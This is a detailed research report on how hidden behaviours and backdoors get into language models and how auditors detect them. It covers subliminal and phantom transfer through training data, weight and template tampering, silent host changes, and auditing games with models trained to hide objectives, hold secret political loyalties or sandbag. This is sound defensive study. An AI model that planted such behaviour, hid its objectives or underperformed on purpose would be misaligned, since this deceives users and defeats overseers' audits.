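In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that, unlike poisoned documents, contains neither a trigger nor the unwanted behaviour. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then picks cats more often than before.

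In the original experiments this worked when teacher and student came from the same model, and Cloud and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect that. In simplified form, suppose both start from the same weights and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. A student that takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, with squared error as the measure of the gap, changes its own weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

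Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even when the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Subliminal learning is much stronger when the teacher and student models share a starting point, but it now appears possible without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists generated by small teacher models whose full pretraining history is public. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and were pretrained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with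 a median gain of 0.8 percentage points.

The signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in their Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another model family.

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is reliable. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in at most 13% with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 9%. The effect also appeared only at some sizes of adapter, a small add-on trained in place of the full weights, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the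 weights, but in a far smaller model, so differences in settings may explain the conflicting results.

### Open models that learn from closed ones

Many developers train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. If the teacher is a closed model from a different company, the student normally has a different starting point, so lists of numbers would transfer little of the teacher's hidden behaviour, though ordinary text transfers more. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), behaviour can transfer between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

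The main evidence comes from *Phantom Transfer* by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026). They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while it gave short answers to 52,000 everyday requests. They then removed every answer that matched a list of about 100 telltale patterns or that another model rated as even slightly favourable to the target. The remaining answers look ordinary, such as a temperature conversion or a definition of an API.

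After training on answers from a teacher model, Google's open-weight Gemma-3, the closed student model GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers, Catholicism in 64% and the United Kingdom in 50%. These figures come from runs that left out a random tenth of the data. Students trained on clean data stayed near zero. When another model reworded every answer before training, the figures were still 60%, 44% and 44%.

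The attack also worked in the other direction, with the closed model GPT-4.1 as the teacher. The open-weight models Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 picked up nearly all the preferences. The exception was the preference for Stalin, perhaps because GPT-4.1 refused to role-play it. An open-weight developer that trains on a closed model's answers can therefore introduce a bias that neither its staff nor its filters can detect in the text. A closed model's host could also cause this deliberately by adding a hidden instruction to the prompts of a customer it suspects of copying the model.

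The experiment gave the attacker an advantage, because every answer came from a teacher instructed to favour the target. In a smaller test, Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. A likely reason for the difference is that clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the hidden behaviour, while every clean answer weakens a preference that is spread across many topics. If so, an attacker might be able to plant a fixed trigger with a few hundred web pages, but would need to control a large part of the fine-tuning data to plant this sort of subtle bias.

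A closed model could misbehave only on a secret trigger, and a rival could train a model from another family on its answers to ordinary questions. Draganov and colleagues made a password-triggered version of their attack, but they built the condition into the training data, so their result doesn't show whether a backdoor that never fired in the collected answers would pass to the rival's model.

Distillation also complicates comparisons between open and closed models. If both have the same slant, one may have learned it from the other, and an auditor who counts them as two independent cases will overestimate how often such slants arise.

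### Backdoors that a model works out for itself

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, which Lamerton and Roger define as backdoors that emerge when a model generalises from training examples that are each harmless. A related effect in one of Betley's experiments shows how this can happen. As Draganov and colleagues recount, training on facts about Hitler led a model to take on a Hitler persona. Each such fact can be harmless on its own, but the model has learned in pretraining whom the facts describe, and it adopts the rest of his character.

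A backdoor makes hidden behaviour depend on a condition, such as the prompt mentioning a particular year. For example, a dataset might contain ordinary answers for most years but, for one year, answers that reflect a notorious person's harmless tastes. If a model trained on this data links those tastes to the person, it might also express the person's violent views when a prompt mentions that year. Someone reading the examples one at a time would find nothing to remove, because none of them pairs the year with anything violent.

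Reading the examples together works better, at least for a reader who knows what to look for. Draganov and colleagues gave a language model a full description of the attack and asked it to check two of Betley's datasets, the Hitler one and one about Israeli dishes. The model flagged every poisoned example in both. A check for unusual word frequencies caught all of the Hitler examples and none of the dishes. A real defender wouldn't have the description and would first have to suspect the right pattern.

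A developer could assemble such a dataset by accident, and the resulting hidden behaviour would look as if someone had planted it deliberately.

### The claim about DeepSeek R1

One case is said to show a model being poisoned through public text outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a researcher called Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 6 February 2025), a blog post by the people who made the claim.

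Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and kept a public repository of them for more than 25 models. According to the post, a short prompt that mentioned Pliny by name made R1 drop its restrictions without using the internet. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 learned the jailbreak from the repository during training.

The evidence for this is thin. They do not report how often the prompt worked or whether it worked with an invented name in place of Pliny's. They did not examine DeepSeek's training data or include a statement from the company. They list a tweet by Figueroa as confirmation.

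Another possible explanation is that R1 was simply easy to jailbreak. It may also have learned about Pliny's reputation from social media posts in its training data and responded accordingly, which would be an effect of training data but hardly a planted backdoor. Live web search could also explain the result. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny credited a similar jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to the model's search tool, which had found text he had put online months earlier. The blog post says this was not the cause for R1 but gives no evidence.

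R1's training data plausibly included the repository, since it was public. The post is weak evidence that this text caused the behaviour, and it shouldn't count as a confirmed case of poisoning. Because R1's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware could run it offline and compare refusals with Pliny's name, an invented name and no name. This would show whether the behaviour depends on search and whether the name matters, but not which documents the model learned it from. Outsiders couldn't run this test on a closed model, even though its developer may well have collected the same repository.

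### Routes before release

Attackers can use almost every route against both closed and open-weight models. The exception is the fine-tuning service, which changes only the customer's own version of the model. This comparison excludes tampering with copies after release.

| Route | Shared or specific | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text on the public web | Shared | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents sufficed up to 13 billion parameters; survival through safety training untested |
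| Poisoned fine-tuning data, from an insider or contractor | Shared | Souly and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues: both types learned bad behaviour |
| Harmless examples that generalise badly | Shared | Betley and colleagues' datasets, which could also arise by accident |
| Answers from another model | Shared | Draganov and colleagues: slants passed from open to closed models and back |
| Changes to the weights, training code or random numbers by an insider or intruder | Shared | Mathematical proofs and small demonstrations |
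| A backdoor in the downloaded model that a developer builds on | Shared, if the developer starts from someone else's open weights | Khilar's small backdoored models, whose triggers survived further training on clean data |
| Poisoned data that a customer sends to a closed model's fine-tuning service | Specific to closed models | Bowen and colleagues: several GPT models learned political bias |

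## What can change after release in downloaded weights and in hosted services

Open-weight and closed models face different risks after release, and any difference in kind between them most likely arises at this stage. People copy and convert downloadable weights, and anyone who handles a copy can edit it. A closed model stays on its host's machines, where the host can change it at any time without telling customers.

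### Altered copies of open weights

A repackager can fine-tune a model or publish an adapter for users to add to it. Many repackagers offer compressed builds, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A repackager can also leave the weights unchanged and edit the chat template, a short piece of text and code that formats each conversation before the model reads it. An altered template could add a hidden instruction to every conversation. The template is short enough to read, but users may not think to check it.

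Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned open-weight models on poisoned examples in 2026. According to Digital Trends, ten examples were enough to make a model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

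Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, but those had to influence a model that was also training on a full pretraining dataset, whereas Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a finished model. Digital Trends gives no success rate and mentions no trigger, but the French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that the technique can plant behaviour that appears only under specific conditions.

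In a company blog post, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes such a conditional backdoor. He used an adapter to plant it in five open-weight models with different architectures and reports that the models otherwise behaved normally.

An attacker who can edit a model's weight file may not need to train the model to change its behaviour. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, changed ten neurons that are rarely active in ordinary use in an eight-billion-parameter model. The model worked normally on a server repair for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a command to download and run an outside script.

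These demonstrations show that tampering takes few resources, but they don't show how many public copies carry a backdoor. Users can scan a suspect copy, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a practical scanner. An outsider would have to break into the host's systems to make the same edits to a closed model, though an insider at the host might not.

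### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights, downloaders can compute the hash of their own copy and compare. A match shows that they have the file the developer released, even if it came through other servers.

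The published hash has to come from the developer. An attacker who replaces both the file and the hash on a download page will defeat the check, so the developer should sign the hash with a private key. The check must also cover the template and any adapter, which often come as separate files.

A matching hash doesn't show that the file is innocent. If the weights had a backdoor at release, every faithful copy has the backdoor and the correct hash. Suppose that 2% of models carry a hidden behaviour at release, and that later tampering adds it to 1% of the clean copies. These numbers are invented. The share of downloaded copies with the behaviour is then

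2% + 98% × 1% = 2.98%

If every user checks the hash and rejects altered copies, the share falls back to 2%. A hash check can therefore remove the risk added by repackaging, but none of the risk already present at release.

Many users can't check their copy against the developer's hash because they don't use the original file. A compressed build has a different hash from the original even when the repackager is honest. The repackager's own hash shows only that the build arrived intact. Someone could repeat the compression from the developer's weights and compare the results, but only if the repackager publishes the exact software and settings and the process always gives the same output. Repeating a fine-tune would also require the training data.

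flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies to Semgrep's claim that model weights defeat inspection. It argues that the problem is one of integrity, and that users need attested lineage, reproducible training and evidence of tampering. That is a good description of what is missing, but a hash supplies only the evidence of tampering. Reproducible training also requires the data, which rarely comes with open weights.

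### What a host can change without notice

A customer of a hosted service has no model file to hash and compare, so the provider can change the system prompt, update the weights or switch to another model without the customer noticing.

xAI's Grok is the clearest case of a changed prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. In May, the company said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

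If xAI's account of the May incident is right, someone gave a closed model a political slant without changing its weights. Users noticed because Grok raised the topic in unrelated conversations. A subtler instruction, such as one to recommend a particular supplier slightly more often, might have stayed in place much longer.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model itself that made it over-agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and treated the problem as a training mistake. The update had passed the company's checks before release, so even a developer with full white-box access can miss a change that its customers soon notice.

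Faults can also affect only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had no reason to hide them, so a host that deliberately switched models for a few customers would presumably be harder to catch.

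Customers who use open-weight models through a host face the same problem. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host, every hour for more than four months. They sent a one-letter prompt and recorded the probabilities the service reported for the first word or word fragment of its answer. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints changed.

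The raw count exaggerates the contrast between closed and open-weight models, because most of the endpoints served open-weight ones. If every endpoint at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure is treated as closed, closed models had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or roughly 0.3 per endpoint a year. Open-weight models had 34 in 31.5, or roughly 1.1, which is still about four times the closed rate. But three changes is a small number, and the method works only where a service reports probabilities. It also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked about some of the suspected changes, two hosts declined to give details, and xAI and another host did not reply.

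Silent changes are therefore a risk with any hosted service. Someone who distrusts every host can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on their own machine, where it changes only when they change it, but a customer of a closed model can't.

### Testing which model a service runs

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for whether a service runs the model it claims to run. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference model, then compares the two sets of answers. Language models choose words partly at random, so even two answers from the same model usually differ. The test therefore checks whether answers differ more between the two sources than within one source.

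Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. Let k(y, y′) be that count for answers y and y′. Ignoring a scaling factor, the distance between the service and the reference is

average k within the reference + average k within the service − 2 × average k between them

If both sources run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If the averages are 12 within the reference, 14 within the service and 10 between them, the distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. The tester then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups to see how often chance alone gives a distance that large.

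In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of catching altered versions of a model, such as compressed or watermarked ones. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, including every endpoint at Perplexity. Some differed as much as a different model would have. Every endpoint at Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI.

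Compression or a software error can cause a failed test, so a failure isn't evidence of malice. A model can also pass after being changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test had less than a 20% chance of catching compressed versions of smaller models, and did no better than chance when a host randomly substituted another model for 20% of requests. Differences in software also produced large distances between copies of the same model at reputable hosts.

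Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to solve both problems. The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the service. For each word or word fragment, surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The score for an answer is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An honest host may use unusual settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. Mei and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the temperature, which controls randomness, until the scores centre on zero. They then count the answers with z above 3. The service fails the test if that count is higher than the claimed model would normally produce under a range of legitimate settings.

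The table gives the chance of catching a host that claims to run Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B but secretly uses another model for some requests. Each audit used 200 requests at the host's default settings, with answers of up to 400 tokens, and cost less than $0.16 in API charges. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest.

| Substitute model | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
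|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same older release of the model, but the test almost never catches it when it runs on the developer's own platform. Small differences in how a host runs a model can evidently hide a substitution, and they can also cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repeated words, the test wrongly flagged the developer's own Qwen3.8 endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers.

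The same test can expose a hidden system prompt, because the tester can compare the endpoint's answers with those of a local copy running without the prompt. One Qwen endpoint whose host openly adds its own prompt failed 79% of audits that used short answers and 99% of those that used longer ones.

All these tests are much worse at detecting a backdoor, because they compare ordinary answers, and 200 requests would almost never include a rare trigger. If a host swaps the model for only one customer, an audit by anyone else will never include answers from the replacement model.

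Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning may still leave side effects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code for 42 steps, and their test had a better than even chance of detecting the change from how the model continued Wikipedia articles. But they didn't test backdoored models. Papailiopoulos's edit to ten rarely used neurons would probably leave much less to detect.

### The missing reference for closed models

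Gao and colleagues could compare Llama services with Meta's weights, and Mei and colleagues could run Qwen and Gemma themselves. But nobody outside the developer of a closed model has a copy to test in these ways. A tester can see the range of answers GPT-5 gives, but can't check whether the intended weights, with no extra prompt, would give the same range.

The developer's own service can at least serve as a standard for checking resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which resell access to models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Such checks can expose a dishonest reseller, but they rely on the developer's service being genuine.

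Testers can also use a service's earlier answers as the reference. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts for which a model's two most likely first words are almost equally probable. At the lowest temperature setting, even a tiny change to the weights can make a service that used to return both words return only one. They sent each of 53 endpoints up to five such prompts, each three times a day, for 23 days. Eight endpoints showed lasting changes. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which in January 2026 had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer model with 14 billion parameters.

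Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 a year at the average price of those endpoints, so customers could easily watch closed models for changes. But the method compares the service only with its own past, so it would miss hidden behaviour that was already there when monitoring began. When it detects an update, outsiders still can't tell whether the update was harmless. A host could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep answering them as before, although Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that this risks inconsistencies elsewhere.

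Cryptography may let users of a hosted service check which model they are getting without having a copy of the weights. A developer could publicly commit to one set of weights without revealing them, then attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. A faster alternative still needs the host's cooperation. Like a hash, even a perfect proof would show only that the model is the promised one, not that it is free of hidden behaviour.

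### Repairing a service and recalling a file

Defenders of closed models can reply that central control also makes repair much easier. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it could replace the model for all its users without asking them to do anything. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. Some users will never see the warning, and an attacker can keep distributing the bad version.

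This limits how long a hidden behaviour can do harm when the developer is honest and knows about the problem, but it doesn't make the behaviour rarer at release or easier to find. The Anthropic bugs lasted for weeks because the company first had to notice them. The same central control also let a changed prompt reach Grok's users without them doing anything.

The host of an open-weight model can replace a faulty version for its own customers, as Together AI did with its redirection. Someone who runs a local copy gets no automatic updates, whether fixes or unwanted changes.

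Once the developer of a closed model withdraws a version, outsiders can no longer test it and must rely on saved answers or on what the developer chooses to release. A developer that had planted a hidden behaviour could remove it before anyone investigated. Copies of an open-weight model remain available after a recall to attackers and careless users, and to anyone who wants to find out what was wrong with it.

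## Audits of planted behaviour with and without access to the weights

Audits of model organisms come closest to measuring d, the chance that a test finds a hidden behaviour when one is present. Researchers can keep the planted behaviour fixed and vary what the auditor may use, from ordinary conversation to the full weights or the training data.

### A blind test with four teams

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues introduced the blind auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to reward hack, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to not disclose this objective when questioned. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with different levels of access. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

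Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly about its objective had a 0% success rate, but that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. Sparse autoencoders require white-box access because they split a model's internal activations into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. Marks and colleagues also introduced a text-only method, in which the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something as the assistant may still reveal it in another role.

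The game shows that auditors can find a well-hidden objective, but it is weak evidence about how much access to the weights helps. It involved only one model and four teams, so the effect of access is hard to separate from the teams' skill. As Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the game also had no harmless decoys, so it couldn't show how often the same methods would raise a false alarm.

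### Questioning a model with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger ran a harder test on their three Qwen models, which encourage extreme acts for one politician. They had trained the models on 60,237 invented conversations. In some, a user with extreme views wanted to help the politician, and the assistant encouraged them. In the rest, the user either had no extreme views or supported someone else, and the assistant refused.

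The refusals made the loyalty much harder to find by accident. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals showed the behaviour in 22% of conversations where the user had no extreme views, and in 19% of conversations about other politicians. With the refusals, the figures were 1.5% and 0%.

The auditors tried five fixed techniques. They asked the model about its loyalty, wrote the opening words of its answer, wrote the start of a supposedly private notepad, gave it raw text without the usual conversation format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers for each technique, model and level of knowledge.

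| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus the politician's name | 17% |

The 17% is five out of 30 answers to direct questions put to the middle-sized model. Several other techniques found nothing even when the auditor had the politician's name. Knowing the condition but not the name didn't help, presumably because the loyalty appears only when the conversation is about that politician.

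Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and a judge model scores the results. They ran 20 audits of each model at each level of auditor knowledge. The trained models scored close to the original Qwen models until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. Even then, the results could be misleading. By hand count, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of audits, compared with 70% for the original model it was trained from.

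Comparing politicians worked better. When Lamerton and Roger gave the five fixed techniques both the condition and a politician's name, the techniques drew out the behaviour in 18% of answers for the correct politician and 4% to 8% for four others. This is useful for checking a suspicion, but a search across 50 possible politicians and 20 possible conditions, with 20 audits of each combination, would take 20,000 audits.

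These results show that d can be close to zero for an auditor who sees only outputs, even when the behaviour appears 70% of the time under the right conditions. They don't show how much access to the weights would help, because Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods.

### Reading the training data

The loyalty was much easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on poisoned conversations diluted with ordinary ones. They took 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each was as training data. They did not mention loyalties or the politician in its instructions.

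| Poisoned share of the data | How often the loyalty appeared when its condition was met | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The last column shows the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. Precision falls as the poison becomes rarer but stays far above the rate for a random pick. The counts are tiny, and the lowest figure depends on a single conversation. Precision also doesn't account for the poison the monitor missed. At the highest dose, a sample of 100 would contain about 12 or 13 poisoned conversations, and the monitor gave its top rating to five.

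Someone reading the data needs to find only one poisoned example, because it contains both the politician and the condition, whereas a questioner has to guess the two together before the model shows anything. Even at the lowest dose, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned example. Questioning the same three models worked even less well than before, with a detection rate of at most 3.3% when the auditor knew the politician.

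The examples in this experiment encouraged political violence, so they were unusually easy to recognise. Draganov and colleagues planted preferences using answers that looked ordinary individually, and Lamerton and Roger accept that such methods might evade a monitor entirely. Sampling also fails when poison is very rare. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues hid in their pretraining data would almost never appear in a random sample of a hundred, so a monitor would have to read the whole dataset.

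### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues compared white-box and black-box tools on the same models. They gave each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some copies with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and in others with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two training methods to stop each copy disclosing its behaviour, which produced 56 models.

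The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set its system prompt, and in most runs it had one further tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools. The table gives some of the results.

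| Tool added to chat | What the tester must be able to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Send messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | Hold automated conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Change the activations | 22.3% |
| Many generated openings for the model's answer | Write the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| Many generated prompts for the user's next message | Send raw text | 53.2% |
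| Many generated pieces of text to continue | Send raw text | 58.0% |

The three best tools relied on another AI model to write a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which were trained on documents with the weaker of the two methods against disclosure. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations with the same weaker method, and they lowered the average by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger method. No kind of tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on models that combined demonstrations with the stronger method.

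Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages do not show. Using chat alone, the agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. With either of two text-based tools, it succeeded in 15. Another planted behaviour was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the agent got the model to write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how it had been planted.

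The white-box tools often produced evidence that the agent couldn't use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Pushing the activations towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort pursuing these false leads. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. The result is therefore better evidence about what an automated auditor could do with these tools than about what an expert could learn from the weights.

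Sheshadri and colleagues call their three best tools black-box because none of them reads the activations. This label is misleading when comparing open and closed models, because the tools require the tester to write the start of the model's answer or to send raw text with no conversation format. Someone running downloaded weights can always do both, but a customer of a closed service can do them only if the host allows it. If the host accepts only formatted conversations, the customer's success rate is closer to 35.5%, while a downloader can reach 58.0%.

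These figures can replace the invented values of d from the start of the report. Suppose again that 2% of both open-weight and closed models carry a hidden behaviour. Auditors would find it in about 116 of every 10,000 open-weight models and 71 of every 10,000 closed ones, a ratio of 1.6 instead of almost nine. A clean audit would not be very reassuring in either case, since it would lower the chance of a hidden behaviour only from 2% to 0.85% for an open-weight model and to 1.3% for a closed one.

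Real values of d could be higher or lower. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that may make their models easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour developed more gradually. The agent also had ten guesses and was told that every model had something to find, so the benchmark can't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Models that underperform on purpose

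The UK AI Security Institute included harmless models, and false alarms were a serious problem. Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its real ability during tests. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password. A blue team had to identify those two, given the raw weights of all five and a weaker reference model that it knew to be harmless.

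The red team named the two sandbagging models Cedar and Oak. Cedar imitated the weaker model on most tasks. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8 without the password and 11, the correct total, with it. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises that used software tools. Its password was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The red team gave Oak and two of the harmless models odd habits to confuse the blue team.

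In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read test transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but it couldn't train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train them. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | First phase | With training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
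| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the reference model with inactive layers added | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, and said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It was almost certain that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew behaved exactly like the model the team had received as a harmless reference. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Taylor and colleagues say the team's stated probabilities of sandbagging are probably exaggerated, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one.

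The team had relied mainly on prompts, including encouragement, Bible verses and instructions to do badly. It expected encouragement to improve a sandbagging model's performance far more than a harmless one's, but harmless models often improved just as much.

White-box evidence would have served the team better, at least on Cedar, where linear probes for deception gave high scores across many tasks. The team didn't trust these scores enough to act on them. The probes had also responded to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the team had no good way to correct for this. On Oak, the probes did not distinguish sandbagging from honest effort at all.

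Training was the most useful method. The blue team trained a model repeatedly on one correct answer to a test question, then checked whether its score on the rest of the test jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tasks, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but a later check found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. But harmless models can improve too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it.

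Two rules of the game affect how well its results apply to open-weight models. The blue team wasn't allowed to work out which public model each suspect came from, although someone who downloads a modified copy of Llama can compare it with Meta's original. That made the game harder than auditing a repackaged model, but about as hard as auditing a new one. On the other hand, the red team wasn't allowed to train its models specifically to fool white-box detectors, which a real attacker might do. Because the game had only one blue team and so few models, Taylor and colleagues don't offer general detection rates.

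### What each kind of access adds

In these experiments, access to the training data helped auditors most, followed by access to the weights and then to the outputs. This order depends on how the behaviour was planted. Reading the data revealed the politician in Lamerton and Roger's experiment when questioning the model found nothing, but it wouldn't help if an insider had edited the weights directly, because there would be no poisoned examples to read.

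Access to the weights helped more by letting auditors manipulate the model than by letting them look inside it. Training exposed Cedar, and control over the raw text gave Sheshadri and colleagues their best results. Some closed services offer part of this control. A customer who can fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service could train it on one correct answer, as the blue team did, though the host may block the attempt or change the model in ways the customer can't see. These games didn't test scanners that search the weights for a trigger, which are a separate use of white-box access.

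Open weights rarely come with the training data, so someone who downloads a typical open-weight model has only the two less effective kinds of access. A customer of a closed model has the outputs and perhaps a restricted form of training. Only the developer, or someone who downloads a fully open model, has all three.

### Developers' audits of their own closed models

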